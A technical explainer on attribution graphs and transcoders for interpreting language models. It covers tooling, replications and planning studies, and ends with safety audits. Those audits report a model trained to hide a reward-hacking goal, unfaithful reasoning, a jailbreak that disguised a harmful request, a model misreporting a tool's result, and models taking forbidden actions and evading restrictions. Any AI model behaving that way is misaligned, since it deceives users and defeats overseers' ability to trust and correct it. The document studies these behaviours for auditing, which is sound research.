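The transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe. The larger CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features, and each has a decoder vector for every layer it contributes to, 13 or 14 on average in this 26-layer model. At 16 bits per number, these vectors would take up about 155 gigabytes, compared with about 5 for the model. The library therefore keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only as needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models.

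According to its documentation, the library runs 256 backward passes per batch by default. At the default limit of 7,500 features, a graph needs about 30 batches, which helps explain why *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* could compute graphs quickly. A prompt with 100 active features per token reaches the limit at 75 tokens.

### Models with public transcoders

The table combines the sets listed for version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, in documentation from 2026, with the CLTs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2.

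| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes, from the first Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | Not listed |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not listed | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes, from Gemma Scope 2 | 270M and 1B only |

gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, is a mixture-of-experts model, the type for which Shabalin and Piotrowski's advice on dictionary size is hardest to follow. Its graphs therefore need an especially careful look at the error nodes.

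Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. It has transcoders for every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in each of five sizes. For each layer, researchers can choose a transcoder with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that the smaller size may suit circuit work, because the resources needed for the larger one grow quickly with model size. But for Gemma 3 4B, 16,000 features is far below the roughly 41,000 required by Shabalin and Piotrowski's rule of four features per neuron. Someone studying one prompt on a small model can probably use the larger size.

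Since then, public transcoders have not kept up with new models. In late November 2026, the releases that Neuronpedia listed for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 were sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. However, Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 that circuit-tracer had added support for per-layer TopK transcoders.

### A session on Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on this model, and their numbers show what to expect at each step.

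1. **Choose the transcoders.** They used the CLT with 2.5 million features. The per-layer set is a reasonable alternative, and it is the one Neuronpedia first used for its graphs.
2. **Enter a prompt that stops just before the token to explain.** For "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model gives "Austin" a probability of 44%, followed by "not" at 8%.
3. **Choose the output to trace.** Here the top five tokens cover 65% of the probability, and the next five can add at most 18% because the fifth has only 3.6%. That is short of the default 95%, so the graph will have the maximum of ten output nodes, and between a third and a half of the weight in the influence calculation will go to tokens other than "Austin". Tracing "Austin" alone, or its difference from another capital, avoids this.
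4. **Prune.** Hanna and colleagues' link to their annotated Dallas graph opens it at a node threshold of 0.6, which leaves fewer nodes to read than the default.
5. **Check the scores of the full graph.** For comparison, one set of transcoders for GPT-2 had a replacement score of about 0.72 before pruning. If the score is much lower, it is worth finding out where the error nodes are before labelling anything.
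6. **Label and group.** Clicking a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and the texts that activate it. The user pins the important nodes to a separate pane and groups them into supernodes. Hanna and colleagues found Texas features here and California features in a parallel graph for Oakland.
7. **Intervene.** They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original activation, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They chose a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

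After the intervention, "Sacramento" had a probability of 30% and "Austin" had fallen to 9%. The second most likely token, at 11%, was "San", which could begin the name of a city in Texas or California. The experiment supports the claim that Gemma 2 2B uses Texas as an intermediate step, but it needed strong changes and had no control with random features.

In a second example, Hanna and colleagues tested Spanish-language features on the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". They set these features to −2 times their activation at every position except the special first token and kept them there while the model wrote. The model continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The text was still about basketball, which supports the idea that the model has separate features for the language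 and the sport.

### Working without code

Neuronpedia generates a graph from a user's prompt in a few seconds, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). The page handles pruning, labelling and grouping, and users can share annotated graphs by link. Scripts can request the same graphs through an API. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software after checking the file with the site's validator.

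Neuronpedia labels features automatically. Its older method relied mainly on the tokens where a feature was active, so it often missed features that promote the next token. For example, it labelled one such feature "citation numbers". The newer method also gives the labelling model the tokens that follow and the tokens whose logits the feature raises. It labelled the same feature "say 8", since the next token was always an 8. Lin warns that the newer method may miss subtle patterns spread over longer texts, so the example texts still need checking.

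Users can intervene on features from the same page, which Neuronpedia calls steering. When Lin suppressed the "capital" group on a Dallas prompt, the model answered "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group produced "Albany", the capital of New York. Users can also search for a feature outside the graph and add it, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". These results fit the two-step explanation.

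In August 2025, the site limited prompts to 64 tokens and did not yet allow steering on Qwen3 4B. It has since moved its circuit tracing to new, faster open-source software. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) expects the extra speed to allow longer prompts and larger models.

### The joint replication in 2025

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI pooled their replications. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that three separate implementations gave generally sensible graphs. These were circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's Attribute library, which supports CLTs, and the code Goodfire wrote for its study of "greater than" in GPT-2.

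Gemma 2 2B got from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features for clause boundaries that affect how the model reads "Because the suspect changed the file". The file could be what the suspect changed or the subject of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

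Some results were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated feature for the rhyme. The researchers could not tell whether the models really combine several rough rules or whether the transcoders split one rule into pieces. Addition posed a similar problem. Earlier work using other methods had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs showed features that act as a lookup table for particular combinations of numbers. The researchers suspect that transcoders break up such geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. The behaviours they studied were also often less interesting than those in Haiku, since the models were much smaller.

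The groups also compared types of transcoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs had somewhat higher replacement scores than PLTs, even with the same number of parameters. JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK transcoders all worked reasonably well. Training GPT-2's transcoders further to match the original model's next-token probabilities reduced the difference from 0.33 to 0.20 but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model with more accurate outputs therefore does not necessarily give better graphs.

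For a given number of nodes in the final graph, starting with a transcoder that has 5 to 10 times as many active features as needed and pruning the graph works better than training a very sparse transcoder. For about 10 nodes per token, that means starting with 50 to 100 active features per token. The sparsest sets in Gemma Scope 2 have only 10 to 20, so this finding favours the denser ones.

Some of the groups' results conflict. Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled tokens gave significantly worse transcoders, while the joint study found that it made training less stable but had little effect on the final result. Sufficiently large batches may make shuffling less important.

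The advice on skip connections also differs. In the joint study, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error of PLTs on GPT-2 but usually did not improve the replacement score, while on Llama they gave a small net advantage. Reconstruction error reflects everything the linear connection carries, including errors from earlier layers, whereas the replacement score counts only what comes from features. Four months later, Google DeepMind called skip connections strictly beneficial for Gemma Scope 2 and recommended using them. Both could be right for the models tested. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without the connection, so researchers can compare their replacement scores on the prompts of interest.

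### Common failures

Running out of memory is usually the easiest problem to fix. The user can shorten the prompt, load the model at 16-bit precision, compute fewer backward passes at once, or lower the limit on features. *CodeCircuit* combined 16-bit precision with batches of 64 and a limit of 8,192 features, and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* kept only 4,096 features. Skipping long prompts changes the sample, though, and graphs with different feature limits may not have comparable scores.

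circuit-tracer normally relies on TransformerLens, a library that covers most common open models. For other models, it can use a more general library called NNsight. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the NNsight version works for any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. This version is slower, uses memory less efficiently, and is still experimental. Gemma 3, which has the most complete set of transcoders, requires it. The 27B Gemma 3 model alone needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, and the 2025 release of circuit-tracer expected the whole model to fit on one GPU.

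If a model has no transcoders, researchers can train them, for example with Draye and colleagues' CLT-Forge, or use neurons instead, as Arora and colleagues did. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trained its own transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. New transcoders also need a configuration file and a set of example texts for every feature, which provide the evidence for labeling the graph's nodes.

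Transcoders can also load without an error and still fit the model badly. *CodeCircuit* and one of circuit-tracer's demonstrations use transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to study its chat version. This may work, but fine-tuning can change the MLPs that the transcoders imitate, so it helps to compare the two versions' replacement scores on the same prompt. In GPT-2, unusually large activations on the first token distort the scores. The joint study avoided this by putting an end-of-text token before each prompt and leaving that token out of the graph.

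Installing from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, can also cause confusion, because version 0.5.0 of the package there comes from another developer's fork of circuit-tracer. Anyone reproducing a published graph should record which copy of the code they used, along with the transcoder set and the thresholds.

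## Going beyond one short prompt

The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, and its graph explains one word of output. Researchers may also want to explain a long conversation, a whole written answer, or something the model does on many prompts. These require larger graphs, more graphs, or a different kind of analysis.

### What grows with the prompt and the model

A prompt ten times as long needs about ten times as many backward passes, and its graph has about a hundred times as many edges. Larger models can increase both numbers further because their transcoders have more active features per token. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 2.7 times as many active features per token as the largest one for the 18-layer model, so the same prompt would need 2.7 times as many backward passes and produce about seven times as many edges. Each pass also takes more compute in a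 larger model.

Reading time grows too. Default pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes, so a longer prompt still leaves more to read.

For long prompts, the usual approach is to expand only the most influential nodes, stop at a limit and count everything unexplored as error. At 100 active features per token, the limit of 7,500 features in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* covers 7.5% of the features in a 1,000-token prompt and 0.75% in a 10,000-token prompt. Most features in a long text have little to do with any one output token, so the graph loses less than these percentages suggest. But the program can only rank features by the paths it has already found, so it may never reach a feature that acts through many weak paths. One check is to raise the limit and see whether the replacement score improves.

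Researchers can also shorten the text. Earlier work had provoked distress in Gemma 3 27B with three turns of impossible arithmetic puzzles and firm rejections from the user. To trace this distress using fewer tokens, Shabalin and Piotrowski condensed the exchange into a single turn and added a steering vector. They then built a graph from the model's neurons and had a language model pick out those related to apology and distress. The result shows that neuron graphs can work on a model of this size. It is weaker evidence about what causes distress in the long conversation, because the prompt was different and the language model selected neurons that fit the expected themes.

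### Averaging features over a conversation turn

Der and colleagues reduced the number of nodes by changing what a feature describes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t ,$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Details that matter for only one token mostly average out, while the topic and tone of the turn remain. Each turn then has about 128 active features per layer, whatever its length. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with autoencoders at four layers, that makes about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

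The model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model, and training one autoencoder took about an hour and a half on four H100s. Each edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the average gradient of the target over the source turn. The edges pass through the model's own MLPs, so they are estimates, unlike the exact sums in a transcoder graph.

Der and colleagues tried this on a single hand-picked conversation of 14 turns, in which the model went from refusing a request to complying and finally to repeating itself. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, from which they picked out a short chain by hand. It led from a feature for repetitive text back to one for jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they used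 ordinary per-token features, combined over each turn, none were specific to jailbreaks, and the repetition traced back to features for chemical names and JSON, a data format, which did not explain it.

A more controlled example gave weaker results. The researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. They measured how much of the system prompt's total effect on the output came from the relevant paragraph. This share was higher for every question than for a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the share from the paragraph about showing one's work rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. Per-token features gave nearly the same increases, so averaging made the graph smaller here but did not identify the relevant paragraph much better.

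The main test used 300 held-out conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. For each graph, the researchers took the 40 strongest edges between layers, added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, and measured the change in the target's preactivation. Including two other types of autoencoder, they made 36,000 interventions. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge almost every time, and at least 95% of the time on every graph. The size of the change also correlated with the size of the edge, though less strongly for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and less strongly in longer conversations.

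The agreement in sign is not very strong evidence. An edge is based on a gradient, and a vector of length 1 is probably small compared with the residual stream, so the gradient should usually predict the direction of the change. The correlations are harder to interpret because an edge depends on how active the source feature is, while the added vector had the same length for every feature. Even perfect edges would therefore not have given a perfect correlation.

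Turn-averaged features also had the lowest completeness and replacement scores of the three types. The best scores came from a nested autoencoder, in which half of the features learn to reconstruct the turn average and all of them together reconstruct individual tokens. Scores rose with conversation length for all three types, and Der and colleagues do not know why.

Averaging features over a turn discards information about individual words. A language model that saw only the feature descriptions picked the matching text out of ten 95.0% of the time with the best per-token features and 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged ones. When asked which list described a turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons, but this result depended on the judge's setup, and in one of four setups the choices were close to chance. Turn-averaged features therefore seem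 better for finding which turn mattered and what it was about, and a per-token graph seems better for finding which word mattered.

### One graph for each output token

A graph traces back from one output token, so covering a 200-token answer takes 200 graphs. Researchers instead choose the tokens where they think something was decided. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

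The graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model planned its rhyme before writing the second line. The researchers had expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then promoted features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line, which promoted the final word. A token-by-token steering test confirmed that changing the planned word affected the ending only when the researchers steered at the line break.

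This graph could not show whether the plan also shaped the words in between, so the researchers computed another for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features were present, and they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed these "rabbit" features, the model used a different transition that suited "habit".

The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" features while the model completed 25 randomly sampled poems, and it ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "light". The 70% measures how often an injected word controls the line's ending, not how often the model plans one itself. On ordinary poems, the researchers found features for planned words only about half the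 time.

### Planning in models of different sizes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning). Finding a future word in the model's activations is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable outputs but isn't planning. On "The capital of Texas is", a representation of "Austin" may cause the model to output "Austin", but the model doesn't need it to write "is", so this would not count as backward planning.

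The simplest test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". A model that doesn't anticipate the noun will tend to write the more common "a".

| Model size | Writes "an" when the noun needs it | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never, because it always writes "a" | Seldom active |
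| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Active, but far fewer when the model is wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many active, whether the model is right or wrong |

The researchers then changed the planning features. Setting them to zero made the models worse at writing "an", and multiplying them by five on examples the models had failed made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", which the models write by default. Boosting random features did not help.

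The "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker than without freezing, so a good part of it must pass through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. The researchers reply that "is 1" is unlikely to be a unit, yet the 14-billion-parameter model correctly continues "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is". Smaller models could work out the number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". A similar test with Spanish articles was less successful. In all of these tasks, the model only has to plan about one word ahead.

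Couplets require looking further ahead, and the results were mostly negative. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time on a set of 985 opening lines, or 80% counting rhymes that share only a vowel. In the graphs for the larger models, features for the end of a line became active late in the second line. Interventions indicated that these features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This suggests that the model mostly starts the second line without a plan and looks up a rhyme when it needs one.

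To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated those for another sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The researchers then removed the last word from the lines written under steering. These lines did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did, as they should have if the model had been writing towards that rhyme.

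There were exceptions in the largest model, where some graphs contained a feature for saying "night" before the model began the phrase "in the night". When the researchers steered towards such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word. These features appeared in a small minority of couplets.

Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, but the two studies also differ in method. Lindsey and colleagues injected whole words, while the Qwen3 experiment on couplets injected sounds. Many last words can fit the same sound, so a sound gives the model a less specific target.

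### Connections that hold across prompts

Rather than compute many graphs, researchers can examine the part of an edge that depends only on weights and is the same on every prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses information of this kind to label features automatically, and Ameisen and colleagues call this part a virtual weight. For a cross-layer feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, it is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^{\!\top} W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} .$$

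Suppose $s$ is at layer 3 and $t$ is at layer 5, and the decoder vectors of $s$ for layers 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.3 and 0.2 with the encoder vector of $t$. The virtual weight is the sum, 0.5. When $s$ has an activation of 4, it adds 2.0 to the preactivation of $t$ at the same token through the residual stream. The virtual weight excludes effects that travel through attention heads, because those also depend on where the heads attend.

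Many virtual weights are interference between features that are never active together. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

One way to filter these out is to multiply each weight by the average activation of the source on tokens where the target is active, counting all other tokens as zero. This gives the expected residual attribution (ERA):

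$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij} .$$

TWERA is a related filter that also removes reliable inhibition. It uses the target's activation instead of just whether the target is active, and divides by the target's average activation. Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.5, and its target is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1, with the source at 2 each time. ERA is $0.01 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.01$, and TWERA is $(0.02 / 0.01) \times 0.5 = 1.0$. The division keeps a connection from looking weak only because its target is rarely active.

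Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA brought many more interpretable ones to the top. It also kept the two most sensible connections from the original list, which were with another feature for saying the name of a game and a feature for ultimate frisbee. However, many connections with extremely small virtual weights now ranked near the top because their features are often active together. A high TWERA can therefore reflect a shared topic more than influence.

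Restricting the analysis to one subject worked better. Most connections among features active on two-digit addition problems made sense. For example, "say a number ending in 5" features receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". But the weights describe the replacement model, so experiments are still needed to show that the original model uses these connections.

Lindsey and colleagues found the model using one such connection outside arithmetic problems. The "6 + 9" feature was active in a list of academic citations, on volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998.

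Comparing pruned graphs can make mechanisms look less general than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature missing from one graph may have been active but just below the pruning threshold, so it helps to check activations before concluding that two prompts use different mechanisms.

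Ameisen and colleagues consider globally valid connections the goal of circuit research, and say that their graphs do not reach it. To add attention to the virtual weights, they would need to compute a set of weights for every head and account for combinations of heads and for where each head attends.

### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, so there is a lot of text to trace through and there are many output tokens. With 100 active features per token, a graph of the answer after 5,000 tokens of reasoning would start from about 500,000 active features, and a limit of 7,500 features would cover 1.5% of them. Qwen3 models can reason this way, but the planning study used short prompts.

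Tracing only the final answer can be enough when that answer is a single token, as in Lindsey and colleagues' study of cases where a model's written reasoning did not match its internal steps. Other behaviours, such as pursuing a hidden goal, may have no single revealing token. For these, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests tracing back from a direction in the model's activations that represents an action such as refusing, an approach few studies have tried. Researchers could find the direction by training a classifier on the activations or by subtracting the average activations for one kind of response from those for another.

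For mixture-of-experts models, the results so far mostly concern neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ran their test of two-word phrases on Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron picked out the phrase 20.1% of the time, far more often than neurons in an ordinary model but far less often than transcoder features. They suggest that having many more neurons lets such models represent more specific concepts. A graph built from neurons would have to treat the choice of experts as fixed, like attention patterns, and so could not explain that choice.

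The most detailed case studies are still those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight 2024 model that much more capable models have since overtaken. For open models, the Qwen3 study describes circuit research above 8 billion parameters as rare, and attributes the shortage of large-scale feature work to a lack of public transcoders. Running the graphs is less of an obstacle, since the study's experiments took about a day on one GPU with 140 gigabytes of memory and about 3 terabytes of disk space. The models' small size also limits what researchers can study, because the 14-billion-parameter model still struggles with complex planning.

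The method transfers to other kinds of model. Mazur and colleagues traced how the image generator FLUX.1 combines text and image information, and repeated some of the results on two other image models. Each graph takes 40 minutes and explains only one feature at one position and one step of image generation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to prompts that contain images, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses transcoder circuits to study models trained on data from individual cells.

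## Using attribution graphs in safety investigations

When a language model misleads a user or refuses a harmless request, the right fix depends on the cause. A false statement might come from a memorized error, confusion about the task, or something closer to an intent to deceive. The output can look the same in each case, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues tried attribution graphs on several such problems, and Anthropic later used them while testing a model for release.

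### A model trained to hide its goal

A reward model scores a language model's responses during training. Reward models have biases, and a language model can get higher scores by catering to them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), another team deliberately trained a model to do this:

1. They added fictional documents to its pretraining data, describing a study at Oxford that had found a list of such biases.
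2. They trained the model to act on some of the biases and left the others out.
3. They penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motive secret when asked.

The model also began to act more often on the biases left out of step 2. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining data, and found a feature for the biases in the fictional study. On ordinary text, the feature was active almost only in passages about the study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as chat messages, it was active on all 100. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris (one of the biases concerns poems). Five other features that seemed related to the biases behaved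 similarly, though one was active in only 19% of the chats.

They then built graphs for three biased responses. In the first two, the bias features got most of their input from features for the chat format and for AI, and they combined with features for the topic, such as poetry or law, to produce the response. Suppressing the bias features changed the output each time:

| Request | Biased response | Trained directly? | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
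|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about writing the poem | No | Probability falls from about 48% to 12% |
| Top law schools | Urges the user to call 911 about crimes | No | Falls from 42% to 6% of 50 samples |
| Top law schools | Urges the user to vote | Yes | Falls from 56% to 0% of 50 samples |
| Best ingredient for a soup | "Chocolate" | Yes | Answer changes to "vegetables" |

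In the graph for "chocolate", the path through the bias features was weak. Stronger paths came from features that are active in recipes without chocolate, such as features for herbs. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had also built a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. The habit and the goal are hard to tell apart from the model's answers, because both lead to the same word. A repair that removes the goal could leave the habit in place.

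The investigators knew the goal, the list of biases and which ones the model had been trained on. They identified the bias features before building the graphs, and counting how often a feature is active in 100 chats doesn't require a graph. The transcoder's training data included the documents that described the goal, an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary model could not count on. The study is therefore good evidence that graphs can show how a known goal affects a response, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal an unknown one.

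### Written reasoning that differs from the computation

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and investigators often read these steps to find out what the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues compared three maths problems. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as it had written.

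In the second, the model had to compute the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the answer looks like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues add that the model might have done something the graph missed, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for "4 / 5 → 0.8", so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8.

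The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested, a test that needs no access to the model's internals. On the cosine problem, the model's written steps then led to whatever answer the user had given. On the square root problem, the model still computed 8 as the root of 64 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test would have been enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a hint is driving the reasoning. The graph also shows how the model used the hint, in this case by division.

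The graph holds attention fixed, so it does not explain why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues also call the example somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about the result beforehand, which an auditor might not have.

### How refusals arise

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which form a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either product alone. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the word "I".

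They also looked for structure shared by many refusals, using both the weights that hold across prompts and attribution graphs for 200 harmful requests from a public dataset. They found that features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer security, are mostly active on ordinary text. These features feed into features for harmful requests in general, which are mostly active in chats. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general representation of a harmful request.

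Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they fell into loose groups, so refusal in this model is probably more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

The scarcity of refusal features also matters for the hidden-goal study, because its transcoder was not trained on chat data either. If fine-tuning created new features for pursuing the goal, that transcoder could easily have failed to capture them.

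Graphs were less complete for a jailbreak that disguised the subject of a harmful request. They showed that the model did not recognize the request as harmful when it began its reply, because it was assembling the disguised word piece by piece. They did not show why it failed to refuse once it had written the word, since the relevant features were inactive or only weakly active. To find out why, the researchers compared the graph with one for the same request in plain words, which suggested a missing feature. When they activated that feature, the model could refuse at once. The later refusal, at the start of the next sentence, also depended on attention patterns.

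### Two cases from a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran before release. It includes two investigations with attribution graphs. These graphs used the weakly causal crosscoder, a different kind of dictionary, in place of transcoders.

The first investigation began when automated tests showed that the model sometimes misreported the output of a tool. In one example, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported the tool's output as 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the investigators asked whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

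The graph showed two competing paths. One ran from the tool's result to 492, and the other ran from the question, where the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The second path determined the answer. Anthropic considers this a more benign explanation than intentional deception.

The investigators cross-checked this with two other methods. The first was an activation oracle, a copy of the model that Anthropic fine-tuned to describe the content of an activation vector in words. When they applied it just after "491", it described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. The second was to have the model continue the conversation as the user, which produced questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?" Features for deception were also active after the answer. Anthropic concludes that the wrong report came from the earlier calculation, but that the model then recognized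 it as misleading.

The graph was useful here because the active features alone suggested deception. It shows where the number came from, but it doesn't explain why the model falsely attributed that number to the tool. Anthropic describes no intervention on either path. A direct test would have been to suppress the features for the precomputed answer and check whether the model then reported 492. An easier test would be to give the model problems it can't solve before the tool call and check whether it still misreports the results.

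The second investigation examined what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48, with growing signs of distress. The graph traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. This matched the output of an activation oracle, which described 48 as the standard answer to the problem.

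The investigators had an independent check here, because the training label for the problem was wrong and had rewarded the model for answering 48. The label alone would have suggested that the model had memorized the answer. The graph adds evidence for this explanation over a simple arithmetic error.

### Other tools in the same audits

Anthropic answered most other questions about Claude Opus 4.6's internals without a graph:

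- **Why did early versions switch languages?** One reply to an English message came in Russian. An activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia both indicated that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before it answered.
- **Why did it refuse to help with some safety research?** Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while it read the user's message, before it had written anything. This supports the view that it really classified the request as harmful.
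- **Does it behave better because it suspects a test?** The investigators subtracted a steering vector for being tested and repeated the evaluations. One of the four vectors they tried moderately increased misbehaviour in a broad automated audit, while random vectors had much smaller effects. In three tests of more serious misconduct, including blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

These tools scale better than attribution graphs, which require someone to find a suspicious token first. The autoencoder covers a single middle layer and, once trained, can process any transcript. Anthropic used it to monitor a fraction of the transcripts from training, and features for suspecting a test correctly detected that suspicion in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts.

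The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, relies on similar evidence. In rare episodes, early versions of the model took forbidden actions and tried to get around the restrictions on them. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even where the written reasoning left the model's intentions ambiguous. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card's methods, the investigators used gradients to identify which autoencoder features mattered for the behaviour. This method identifies the features that influenced an output but, unlike an attribution graph, does not show the steps that connect them.

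It is unclear how much developers still use attribution graphs in late 2026. By February 2026, Anthropic was using them on selected transcripts, as one tool among several. This is probably largely because graphs are slow to produce, have limited coverage, and require training features for each new model.

### The dispute over practical value

Supporters of studying a model's mechanisms argue that its behaviour and written reasoning can both fail to reveal what matters. In the joint replication of 2025, Lindsey and colleagues credit behavioural experiments with discovering many important phenomena, including unfaithful reasoning. But they argue that some questions, such as whether a model knows it is misbehaving, are hard to settle without looking inside the model. They favour graphs mainly because graphs help researchers find hypotheses, whereas a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's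 activations, can only test for a concept that a researcher already has in mind.

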